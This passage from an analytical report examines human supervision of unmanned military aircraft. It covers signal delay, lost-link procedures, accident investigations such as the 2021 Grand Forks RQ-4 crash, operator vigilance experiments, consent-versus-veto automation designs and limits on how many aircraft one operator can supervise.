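A predictive display can compensate for some of the signal delay. Thirtyacre proposes one that would predict the aircraft's movement from its performance, the pilot's input and the measured latency. In the rolling example, the display would add 10 degrees to the old reading. The pilot would centre the stick when the predicted bank reached 20 degrees, and the aircraft would stop rolling there. Thirtyacre did not test such a display. It could predict the pilot's own aircraft fairly well, but not a gust or an opponent's decision to reverse a turn. It would also not shorten the 29 seconds of human time in the missile example. The advanced traffic display would probably help more there, since it saves 7.8 seconds, or about 1.4 km at 175 metres per second.

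Thirtyacre also suggests letting the aircraft control its own airspeed during a fight, so that the delay would no longer affect the throttle. Onboard avoidance goes further by letting the aircraft choose and fly an entire manoeuvre. Kenny and Fern tested a version in which software proposed an altitude change that the pilot could accept or reject. If the pilot did nothing for five seconds, the software made the change. Pilots responded in 3.45 seconds on average, and the aircraft followed 90% of the alerts correctly, compared with 74% when pilots edited waypoints. The automatic changes contributed to that improvement, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well pilots judged the proposals.

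Five seconds may be too short for a pilot to veto a manoeuvre over a satellite link. If the timer runs on the aircraft and the signals take two seconds in total, the average answer arrives after 5.45 seconds, once the manoeuvre has begun. A longer timer would give the pilot time to refuse, but would delay the manoeuvre whenever the pilot failed to answer. With a collision less than a minute away, designers may reasonably prefer to let the aircraft act first and the pilot correct it afterwards.

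Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, replace the fixed timer with one that depends on the danger. Their software is for an aircraft that can avoid others by itself but whose remote pilot may have a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Broadly, it works like this:

1. Before the flight, the designers calculate how long the aircraft can safely wait in each of many possible encounters. The calculation considers the other aircraft's relative position and height, its speed and heading, and whether the two are getting closer vertically.
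2. For every second of an encounter, the calculation compares waiting with avoiding immediately. The penalty for waiting grows as the predicted gap between the aircraft shrinks.
3. In flight, the software looks up the result and waits for the pilot for up to that long.
4. If a command arrives in time, the software keeps the pilot's kind of manoeuvre, such as a turn instead of a climb, and adjusts it to the current positions.
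5. If no command arrives, the onboard system takes over.

In 10,000 simulated encounters, this method increased the use of pilots' commands by 15.81% compared with onboard avoidance alone and caused no near mid-air collisions. When the software blended a command, it followed the pilot's preferred approach 84% of the time. But the simulations ran faster than real time, without live pilots, so they can't show whether a person would understand why the aircraft accepted one command and overruled another.

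Safe waiting times also depend on how designers expect the other aircraft to move. Tabassum and Bai assumed it would turn at no more than 5 degrees per second. A fighter can turn more than twice as fast, so a wait that is safe near an airliner may be too long near an enemy fighter.

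## What happens when the link fails and how control is regained

When the link fails, the pilot can no longer send an override, and the aircraft does what its planners stored for that case. Details vary, but a lost-link program works roughly like this:

1. A timer on the aircraft restarts every time a valid message arrives from the control station.
2. If the timer reaches its limit, the aircraft enters the lost-link state. Some aircraft then also change the code that their transponder, a device that answers radar, sends to air traffic controllers. The US code for an unmanned aircraft with a lost link is 7400.
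3. The aircraft circles or keeps to its route for a set time while its radios try to reconnect, on a backup link if it has one.
4. If a valid message arrives, the crew can take control again and decide whether to resume the mission.
5. If none arrives, the aircraft follows the contingency route for that part of the flight, usually back to base.
6. At the base it lands itself or, if it can't, circles until a local crew makes contact by line-of-sight radio.
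7. If nobody makes contact before the fuel runs low, some aircraft fly to an empty area and terminate the flight.

The timer measures only how long the aircraft has gone without receiving a message. If only the aircraft's transmitter fails, messages from the control station keep restarting the timer, so the crew may have to stop transmitting on purpose to make the aircraft return home.

The timer's length is a compromise. The table is for an aircraft cruising at 340 knots with link A from the earlier comparison, which fails about three times in 30 hours for an average of 36 seconds.

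| Timer | Share of interruptions that outlast it | Average number of lost-link events in 30 hours | Distance flown before the aircraft reacts (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 76% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 minute | 19% | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 minutes | 0.7% | 0.02 | 17 |

With the shortest timer, the aircraft would repeatedly start its lost-link program during interruptions that were about to end anyway. The longest timer would prevent almost all of these unnecessary starts, but after a real failure the aircraft would fly 17 miles before starting the program.

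A Global Hawk seems to have gone through most of this sequence over the Mediterranean in May 2022. According to ItaMilRadar's *Technical problem for a USAF Global Hawk* (2022), a post on a flight-tracking site, the aircraft had left Sigonella in Sicily and was over Greece at 02:12 when it began to transmit 7600, the general code for lost communications. It flew on for about 40 minutes and then turned back. Contact returned at around 06:00 over the Ionian Sea, and the aircraft resumed its mission, reaching the eastern Black Sea by 13:00.

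The site had data on the transponder code but not the command link, so its account of the cause is an inference. If the account is right, nobody could override the flight for nearly four hours. Forty minutes is far longer than any timer in the table, so the planners had probably programmed the aircraft to continue to a particular waypoint before turning round.

### Turning back, waiting or carrying on

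Most unmanned aircraft turn back toward base when the link fails. Fern, Rorie and Shively note in *UAS Contingency Management* that a crew there can reconnect with the aircraft by line-of-sight radio. Turning back is a sensible default in peacetime because the aircraft ends up near a runway and planners can keep the route away from towns. The main drawback is that the turn may send the aircraft back through traffic it has already passed.

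In war, if an aircraft is programmed to return home when it loses its link, the enemy may be able to end its mission by jamming the link for a few minutes. An enemy who has worked out the return route can also wait along it. But turning back keeps an expensive aircraft, and any secret technology it carries, out of enemy hands.

A holding orbit makes sense when the link is likely to return soon. On link A, only about one interruption in 4,000 would last five minutes by chance. After five minutes, the more likely cause is a broken radio or a jammer, and circling in the same place for another hour probably won't fix either. Controllers can keep other traffic away from an orbit, but Fern and colleagues treat an immediate orbit as more disruptive than any response they tested. An aircraft circling over hostile territory is also an easy target.

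Continuing the mission surprises controllers least, because they already have the route. It may also take the aircraft out of a jammer's range, and a reconnaissance aircraft can still photograph its targets and bring the pictures home. But nobody can stop the aircraft while the link is down. If a missile battery has moved next to the route since take-off, the aircraft will fly past it. An armed aircraft also needs a separate rule about releasing weapons while it is out of contact.

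Planners can mix these responses because the contingency route depends on the waypoint. An aircraft on patrol over the sea might continue to the end of its leg, hold for ten minutes somewhere a jammer is unlikely to reach, and then go home. Near a hostile border, the same aircraft might turn away as soon as the timer runs out.

### What air traffic controllers can cope with

In shared airspace, controllers have to keep everyone else away from an aircraft that nobody can command. Fern and colleagues tested how much the choice of response affects them. Twelve retired controllers, all of whom had worked in the real Southern California approach facility, handled a busy simulated sector with one unmanned aircraft in it. The aircraft was modelled on the Predator and cruised at 110 knots. Each controller worked ten runs of 17 minutes. In two runs nothing went wrong, and in the other eight the aircraft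 did one of four things, twice each:

- It lost its link and turned back to base one minute later.
- It lost its link and turned back eight minutes later.
- It lost its link, stayed on its planned course and returned to its mission altitude after one minute.
- It lost oil pressure and immediately began descending about 10,000 feet to land at an air base near the middle of the sector.

None of these made a statistically significant difference to safety, traffic flow or workload. Controllers rated their workload slightly higher when nothing went wrong (4.02 on a seven-point scale) than when the aircraft turned back after eight minutes (3.64). Most of their work evidently came from guiding airliners into Los Angeles.

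That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The controllers allowed an average of 0.83 losses of separation per run (two aircraft coming closer than the rules permit) when the unmanned aircraft turned back after one minute, and 0.46 during the emergency landing. With only 12 people, the first average has a standard error of 0.27, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.4. Fern and colleagues add that these controllers were unusually skilled and accustomed to slow police aircraft in the sector, and that the experiment had no runs without an unmanned aircraft for comparison.

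The controllers ranked staying on course best for safety, efficiency and workload, followed by turning back after eight minutes, turning back after one minute and, last, the emergency landing. They preferred small changes to large ones and, for the same turn, more notice.

The controllers also didn't have to work out for themselves what was happening, because an actor playing the unmanned aircraft's pilot received an alert and contacted them according to a script. In a real failure, that call may come late, or the pilot may have to find a telephone number first.

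Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, therefore tested the timing. Their simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration used controllers who handle traffic between airports, and it varied two intervals:

- **T1** ran from the moment the aircraft transmitted 7400 until the controller received its lost-link route. It lasted one or four minutes.
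- **T2** ran from then until the aircraft first turned off its original route. It lasted two or four minutes.

The route reached the controller on paper from a manager, by voice from the pilot, or through software that put it directly into the controller's system. Controllers strongly preferred the software. They said they could wait up to four minutes for the route but would rather have it in one. They were firmer about the second interval, T2, which they wanted to be at least four minutes and preferably longer. When T2 was two minutes, many of them had not finished entering the new route before the aircraft began to turn.

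Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing no turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly where software doesn't help. The two-minute figure is a judgement, since the experiment tested only one and four minutes. Four minutes was the longest delay before a turn (T2) tested, so it is better treated as a minimum than as the best value. The finding about unfinished entries seems the most solid because it is based on what controllers managed to do, not only on what they liked.

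Together, the recommendations allow six minutes between the 7400 code and the first turn. In that time an aircraft flying at 110 knots covers 11 nautical miles, and a Global Hawk at 350 knots covers 35. Because the Global Hawk has a turn radius of 5 miles, it would have to be 40 miles from a border ahead of it to follow the recommendations without crossing. Delivering the route instantly would cut that distance to about 28 miles. Otherwise, planners have to choose between surprising the controller with an early turn and risking a border crossing, and in war they will presumably choose the early turn.

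A better solution is to tell controllers the contingency routes before the flight. In earlier research described by Thompson and colleagues, controllers asked for short briefing sheets at their positions showing where the aircraft would go and when. This works only if the aircraft then follows the route and timing on the sheet.

### When the stored response goes wrong

In August 2010 a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland and did not follow its stored response, which was to return to its airfield. It flew on towards Washington and, as Fern and colleagues also mention, entered the restricted airspace around the city. The Navy blamed a software problem. The crew restored the link by switching to a second control station and brought the helicopter home.

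An Army RQ-7 Shadow, a small surveillance aircraft, lost its link near Fort Huachuca, Arizona, at the end of January 2017. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, Colorado, several hundred miles away and far beyond the range of its radio. It had apparently kept flying until the fuel ran out, so clearing the airspace along its expected route home would not have protected people along the route it actually flew.

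Armed forces have sometimes shot down their own unmanned aircraft after losing control of them. In September 2009 a US fighter shot down an MQ-9 over northern Afghanistan after its crew lost control and it headed for the border. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy unmanned jet, over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Russia did not publicly explain the shootdown, but the usual explanation is that the operators had lost control and did not want the aircraft to land where Ukrainian forces could study it.

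When the link fails, a fighter can still shoot the unmanned aircraft down. This crude form of flight termination requires a fighter within reach and someone with the authority to fire at an aircraft that may be about to recover. The Fire Scout's crew regained control, so shooting it down quickly would have destroyed a recoverable aircraft.

Sometimes an aircraft disappears after losing its link and nobody learns why. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that a crew in Nevada lost control of a Predator about 16 hours into a mission in September 2017. The Air Force attributed the disappearance to a lost satellite link that the crew could not restore for "unknown reasons". It had lost another Predator in similar circumstances in 2011, almost 19 hours into a planned 22-hour mission. That crew followed the standard procedures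 for regaining the link, and air traffic controllers and the local landing crew looked for the aircraft without success.

A lost-link program is little help if the fault that cut the link also damaged the aircraft. An electrical failure, for instance, can disable both the radio and the flight computer. From the control station, a broken radio on a healthy aircraft looks much the same as a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* describes a crew that lost every link to an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk that relayed communications, over Afghanistan in August 2011. The crew followed the proper procedures, but the aircraft crashed, and investigators could not establish a clear cause.

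The fault may also be on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Abbreviated Accident Investigation* into the loss of a Predator in March 2016 records that a workstation in the control station locked up at the same time as the datalink failed. The aircraft crashed, and the Air Force did not recover it.

### Losing the link on the runway

The MQ-9 has separate lost-link rules for take-off and landing because an aircraft on a runway can't wait minutes for its link to return, as it can at high altitude. These rules have also caused accidents.

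AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, describes a link failure on 13 June 2021. An MQ-9A was accelerating for take-off, and its pilot was steering right to correct a drift to the left, when the crew lost the downlink, the half of the link that carries the aircraft's status and pictures. The aircraft passed 50 knots without detecting a signal from the control station, at which point its software was designed to continue the take-off by itself. With nobody correcting the drift, the aircraft ran off the runway, hit a sign, damaged its landing gear and burned, at a cost of about $18 million.

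Continuing the takeoff is a defensible rule. An aircraft moving fast with no pilot may be safer in the air than braking on a runway, and once airborne it has time to try to regain its link. But the rule works only if the aircraft is going straight. At 50 knots, an aircraft that starts in the middle of a runway 45 metres wide and points 5 degrees to the left will reach the edge in about ten seconds, or sooner if it is still accelerating.

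The cause was interference with the downlink from another aircraft, which somebody had powered on close to the ground antenna. The board blamed the crew for failing to coordinate this. Poor coordination of frequencies between two test ranges had similarly caused the loss of a Global Hawk in 1999. Moving the second aircraft or waiting a few minutes would have prevented the loss, and either would have been simpler than changing the lost-link program.

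In January 2023, another MQ-9A crashed while landing at Victorville, California. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* reports that a mistake by the pilot led to a lost connection when the aircraft was already too close to the runway. It landed hard and ran off the side.

Losing the link just after touchdown poses a different problem. The U.S. Air Force describes an accident, which cost $21.5 million, in which an MQ-9 landed normally and the pilot moved the throttle lever to idle, as the procedure required. Three seconds later, the control station lost its uplink. The aircraft's lost-link program set the engine to full power to go around, while the lever in the control station stayed at idle.

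If the link returns during the climb and the station sends the position of its lever, the aircraft may receive an order for idle power just when it needs full power. To prevent this, the pilot has to remember, within seconds and with alarms sounding, to move the lever forward before the station reconnects. Regaining control therefore requires both a working link and commands that suit what the aircraft is doing by then.

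### Handing an aircraft to another station

The same problem arises when control passes from one station to another. When the new crew take over, the aircraft may already be flying a contingency route, holding an altitude that someone else commanded, or following a rule that applies only after a failed approach. These are inherited modes, meaning settings or stages of a program that were already active when the crew took control. The crew may have chosen none of them, and their displays may not show them all.

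A careful handover has to settle at least the following:

1. The new station has a working link and the right settings for this type of aircraft.
2. Its controls match the aircraft's present state.
3. The new crew know which route and which overrides are active, and what the aircraft will do next by itself.
4. Both crews agree on the moment when control passes, and the old station stops commanding.
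5. The new crew check that the aircraft obeys them.

Missing the early items has led to Air Force accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate* describes an MQ-9 that lost its starter generator and diverted to an airfield with a different launch and recovery crew. That crew tried to take control without calibrating their station for an MQ-9. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost height, and all three of its flight control assemblies failed. The distant mission crew took back control but could no longer land the aircraft, so the instructor pilot deliberately crashed it in a remote area.

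The mission crew had been flying the aircraft adequately from their station despite the generator fault. The damage came from a new set of controls whose positions corresponded to different commands. Operators regained control in time to choose where the aircraft crashed, but too late to save it.

Lapses of attention can cause crashes, as equipment failures can. A Predator crashed into Afghan mountains on 3 October 2009 while a pilot in the theatre and a pilot in the United States were passing control between them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators blamed "channelized attention", or concentrating so hard on one task that one misses everything else. Handovers make this more likely because both crews have a checklist to finish, and each may assume that the other is watching the terrain.

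A crew that takes over an aircraft also takes over its contingency routes. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss of an MQ-9A that a mission crew had handed to a landing crew. Following the checklist, the landing pilot updated the starting point of the emergency mission, the stored route for a lost link, and tried to send it to the aircraft. The pilot then switched off a modem before landing, which cut one of the aircraft's links. If a crew cuts a link before confirming that the aircraft has received the new route, the aircraft may follow an old route planned for a place it has since left.

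### The crash at Grand Forks

The loss of an RQ-4B at Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021 involved nearly all of these problems. The aircraft crashed 71 minutes after the first fault, even though it was in working order, two stations could reach it, and it had a stored route home that ended in an automatic landing.

The RQ-4 had taken off the day before for an exercise and a test of how accurately it could locate targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that it had been in the air for nearly 14 hours when the workstations in the mission crew's control station locked up. Investigators did not identify the cause for certain, but the pilot had asked for several detailed status reports within one minute, and the logged time of those requests matched the time of the lockup. According to Air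 Combat Command, no documented procedure covered making so many requests so quickly.

Events then went as follows:

| Local time | What the crews did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:16 | The mission crew's workstation locked up. | It headed back to base on a stored route. |
| – | The mission pilot left the frozen station connected. | It stayed high instead of descending as the route required. |
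| – | The mission pilot disconnected the station after the aircraft had passed the final approach fix, the waypoint where the last part of the approach begins. | It was too high to land and flew a stored missed-approach route, which led back to the same fix. |
| – | A second pilot and an instructor connected from the launch and recovery station, but the pilot was slow to set up the workstation. | It continued on the missed-approach route. |
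| – | The second pilot sent an altitude override instead of a new route. | It followed the stored track at the commanded height. |
| – | Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed that the aircraft was too high. | It crossed the fix a second time, about 4,000 feet too high, and began its approach to land. |
| 07:27 | – | It overshot the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway. |

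The official accounts differ slightly on what set off the missed approach. Air Combat Command links it to the pilot's failure to disconnect before the initial approach fix, where the approach starts. According to the accident board's summary, reproduced in CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, the aircraft was too high at the final approach fix. Both can be true, because the pilot probably had until the initial fix to disconnect in time, and the aircraft reacted to its height when it reached the final fix.

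The first mistake was keeping the link. The pilot could not fly the aircraft from a frozen workstation, but the station was still connected, which stopped the aircraft from descending by itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft would have landed on its own if the pilot had cut the connection promptly. Cutting the link was therefore the most useful command available at 06:17. The established procedure required it, though giving up control of a $64 million aircraft can't have been easy.

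A lost-link timer could not help, because it checks whether the radio is working and not whether anyone can use it. Designers could make the station send a regular signal that stops when the pilot's workstation freezes, so that the aircraft treats a frozen workstation as a lost link. This would cause some false alarms, for example when a workstation was only slow, so the signal would need a timer with the same compromise as before. A timer of a few minutes would have been short enough here.

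The second mistake was to change one part of the plan and leave the rest running. The new crew took over an aircraft on a missed-approach route, whose heights were meant to bring it down to the fix at the right level for landing. The altitude override replaced those heights but not the route. Like the Global Hawk's other partial commands, it worked exactly as the pilot had commanded. A new route would have replaced both the track and the heights, so the crew would not have needed to know what the old one would do next.

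On an ordinary 3-degree approach, an aircraft descends about 318 feet per nautical mile, so it needs an extra 12.6 nautical miles to lose 4,000 feet. The RQ-4B, whose long wings make it slow to lose height, came down about 6 nautical miles past the runway. It had evidently descended more steeply than 3 degrees, but still far too shallowly to reach the ground at the runway.

The stored logic treated the two approaches differently, depending on how many times the aircraft had crossed the fix. On the first approach, being too high at the fix led to a missed approach. After the second crossing, the crew had to start a new route themselves. Air Combat Command reports that neither the pilot nor the instructor knew this, and they may well have expected another automatic missed approach. The two approaches would have looked similar from the control station, with the aircraft following its track towards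 the runway, and the crew had not been in control during the first.

Delay on the link had almost nothing to do with the accident, since the crews had more than an hour. They lacked an accurate idea of the aircraft's state, which is the second step in the chain from noticing to effect, and each late or partial command put them further behind. CHIRP, a British charity that collects safety reports, similarly writes that the pilots fell behind the aircraft because they did not understand its control logic. It also suggests that a pilot on board would have been less likely to stay 4,000 feet too high, which is plausible because a pilot looking out of a window would have seen the runway much too far below. But the crew could also have compared the aircraft's height with the plan, and a display that made the comparison for them would remove most of the onboard pilot's advantage.

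The accident board attributed the crash to the second pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct it. It listed the first pilot's late disconnection and the workstation lockup as significant contributing factors. This fairly describes who had the last chance to prevent the crash, but it puts less weight on the design than the sequence of events seems to justify. The design relied on one person knowing that a frozen workstation should be disconnected, and on two others knowing about an exception in a program they had not started. Training can teach both facts, but crews will rarely use them, because workstations seldom freeze and most approaches succeed the first time.

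Changes to the handover look more dependable. The station taking over could show the active route, any altitude or heading imposed by an earlier crew, and what the aircraft would do next without a command. It could also require the new crew to choose a complete route before it accepted a partial override. The crew would need a way to skip this step, because it could take too long when the aircraft was about to hit something. The crew at Grand Forks had time, and the return-to-base command would have given them a stored route, provided that the route began somewhere the aircraft could reach at a suitable height.

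## Whether the operator notices and acts during a long flight

The crews at Grand Forks knew that something was wrong. During most of a long flight, however, the operator has to keep checking for a fault that will probably never appear. According to MIT News, Predator shifts lasted up to 12 hours, and operators spent most of that time watching and waiting. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake".

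### Why watching is difficult

Vigilance is the readiness to notice small changes that come at unpredictable times. When it falls, the operator notices problems late and has less time to complete the override. In 2009 the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight overshot their destination by 150 miles, or 18 minutes of flight at 500 miles per hour. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) attributes the error partly to a loss of vigilance. The pilots were at the controls, so no command link contributed to the delay.

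Psychologists disagree about what causes lapses in attention, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two views. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory experiments, which he says bore people and take away their sense of control. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes lapses more likely however good the display is, because it turns the operator from a controller into a monitor. A better control station could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but on Warm's view the operator would still be monitoring, which people do badly.

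An operator also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator who has lost it may notice a problem at once and still send the wrong command. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set a descent angle of about 3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3-degree descent is only about 770 feet per minute.

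Automation bias is the habit of relying on software without checking that it is right. Operators with this habit don't send an override when one is needed. If software makes 1,000 proposals and only one is wrong, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each will need about five and a half hours to check them all. Most people will stop checking carefully long before that, and usually this will do no harm because almost all the proposals are right.

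Even operators who check may look in the wrong place. Olson writes that pilots of highly automated airliners tend to look at the indications that should confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. They therefore miss actions by the automation they had no reason to expect. On some flight computers, for instance, changing the landing runway deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent, and pilots often don't notice.

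Fatigue can slow every step a person takes in an override. A shift change brings in a fresher operator, who may not know everything the previous one learned. If fuel consumption has been slowly rising for two hours, the outgoing operator may be suspicious, while the new one sees only the current reading, which is within normal limits.

### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how people cope with four hours of this kind of work. Hart's thesis, which Cummings supervised, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail.

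Hart collected complete data from 30 people aged 19 to 32, of whom 43% had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched an area, tracked any targets and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned the routes and prompted the operator to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The operator also had to identify targets, approve weapon launches and answer messages. Only four targets appeared during the session, one each hour. The participants sat in groups of three with snacks, magazines, internet access and their phones. Hart offered a $250 gift card for the best performance.

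The required work took up less than 2% of the session. Participants found extra things to do in the simulation, such as searching more areas, and were busy for 11.4% of the time on average. The interval between plan reviews made no significant difference to that total. From video recordings, Hart classified how they spent their time:

| State | Average share of the session |
|---|---|
| Attending only to the simulation | 34% |
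| Watching the simulation while doing something else, such as eating | 22% |
| Not watching it at all | 44% |

Undivided attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off. One participant slept for nearly half an hour.

People who paid more attention tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The winner gave the simulation her undivided attention for 75% of the session. The man who came second scored almost as well, even though he spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant. He looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour during the debate. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

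Whether occasional looks are enough for an override depends on how much time the operator has. The man who came second looked 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds. In the earlier missile example, the aircraft would reach the edge of the missiles' range in 86 seconds, and the pilot had to notice the danger within about 15 seconds to turn in time. If his looks were brief and evenly spaced, the man who came second would have noticed in time in only about one case in six. His method suited a search in which a new target appeared once an hour.

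Cummings and colleagues also report that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours. If this means that people became faster, practice may have outweighed boredom when the software prompted them. An operator must notice an unannounced fault without such a prompt.

The 44% figure will not apply to every crew. Mkrtchyan and colleagues later used the same simulation with nine students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were distracted only 12% of the time. Professional crews have more at stake than either group, but their shifts can be three times as long. The experiments show that people can become distracted from a quiet task within a few hours, but they do not establish how often this would happen to a military crew.

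### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

Designers can reduce the need for constant watching by having the software propose actions to the operator. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes two ways to do this. Under management by consent, the software waits until the operator approves, so an operator who has stopped paying attention blocks good actions. Under management by exception, the software acts after a set time unless the operator vetoes the action, so an inattentive operator lets bad actions through.

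Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared these designs in a 2002 study in which people controlled up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, consent produced the best performance, the most trust and the highest ratings of situation awareness. But they also cite an experiment in which a veto system improved performance when operators scheduled tasks for several aircraft. Consent requires the operator to answer every proposal from the software, so its advantage probably shrinks as proposals become more frequent.

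Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are good and 5 are bad. The operator answers 80% of the proposals in time and, of those, approves all the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones.

| Result | Software waits for consent | Software acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions carried out | 76 | 95 |
| Good actions missed | 19 | 0 |
| Bad actions carried out | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Bad actions stopped | 3.8 | 2.8 |

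The results differ only because of proposals the operator doesn't answer. The veto system carries out 19 more good actions and one more bad one, so it is better unless a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. A wrong turn across a hostile border could easily do that much harm when the alternative is staying on a safe route for another minute. When a collision is imminent, missing a good manoeuvre may be as bad as making a wrong one, so a veto makes more sense. This comparison doesn't address whether silence should count as permission, which is partly a moral question.

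The example also assumes that people check equally well under both designs. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues think operators are more likely to show automation bias under a veto system. If so, the veto system would let through more bad actions than the table shows.

Requiring the operator's consent has a similar weakness. In an experiment by Dunlap that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, operators had to approve the plans of simulated combat aircraft. They got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the aircraft attacked more things that were not targets.

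Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied this problem with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict. Some conflicts involved an instruction with incompatible goals, while others involved automation that would carry out an instruction inappropriately.

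The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially when short of time, and so failed to stop actions they could have refused. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter did not test a veto system, so their results don't show which design is better. But they are strong evidence that approving an action can involve no more scrutiny than failing to veto it, since these trained pilots missed conflicts even when the software prompted them for approval.

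During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that the system operated by exception, giving its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The RQ-4 pilots in NASA's traffic experiment took 19 seconds on average just to begin entering a manoeuvre. Their task was different, but the result suggests that 15 seconds leaves little time to question what a display shows. The Patriot's displays were also confusing and often wrong, and its operators lacked training, so automation bias can't fully explain the shootdowns.

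### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several aircraft, which makes it harder to notice a problem with any one of them. The usual estimate of the limit has two inputs. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) gives the formula, which researchers first used for ground robots, as

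*N* = (*T*<sub>neglect</sub> + *T*<sub>interaction</sub>) / *T*<sub>interaction</sub>

where *N* is the number of aircraft. If an aircraft can go 600 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time,

*N* = (600 + 30) / 30 = 21

This assumes that the operator moves straight from one aircraft to the next and immediately understands what each one needs. In practice, an aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator has lost track of the situation. If the operator spends another 90 seconds working out what is happening before each interaction, that time belongs with the interaction time:

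*N* = 1 + *T*<sub>neglect</sub> / (*T*<sub>interaction</sub> + *T*<sub>waiting</sub>) = 1 + 600 / (30 + 90) = 6

Without any waiting, this is the same as the simple formula. Here the limit falls by 71%, slightly more than the largest fall in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008). Adding waiting times to that paper's predictions for simulated aircraft lowered the number one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost situation awareness. The number fell by 36% even with a highly automated veto system, which was supposed to reduce operators' workload.

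Six is still too many for an operator who may have to override at short notice, because six aircraft that each need 120 seconds in every 720 would occupy the operator all the time. Even with three aircraft, there is about a one-in-three chance that the operator is busy with one of the other two when an emergency begins. In the missile example, there were only about 7 seconds to spare, so most such delays would make the override fail.

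Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest numbers of aircraft that operators had controlled in earlier studies. Operators who had to manage navigation themselves could control one or two. With some automated navigation and software that needed the operator's consent to act, the number was usually four or five. It rose to between 8 and 12 when the software could act unless the operator vetoed it, or when it handled all the navigation. All these results came from simulations, and the researchers had to judge afterwards how automated each one was.

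The highest figure, 12, was for Tomahawk cruise missiles, to which operators gave only high-level instructions. An operator can supervise more aircraft when each one needs less attention, but won't necessarily notice when one is about to do something wrong. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe a model that accounted for delays and missed targets, in which the best number of combat aircraft was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

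The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* finds that existing formulas give estimates that are too high because they rely on neglect time, which mixes what the machine can do with how people behave.

An aircraft that can fly safely unattended for ten minutes can do so whether its operator is alert or asleep, but the operator may return after eight minutes or twenty. The dissertation therefore splits neglect time, measuring the aircraft's capability separately from the operator's delay in returning.

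### Alerts and the faults they miss

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested whether regular sounds could keep operators attentive. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes became more and less frequent in a cycle, to encourage the kind of attention switching that had worked for the man who came second in Hart's experiment.

The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were already watching the screen when the chimes sounded and couldn't understand why they were being prompted to look. The most distracted participant scored above average with the chimes and higher still without them, but his session without them came second, so practice could explain the improvement. The experiment had only nine participants, most of them already attentive, so it could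 not show much about operators who struggle to concentrate.

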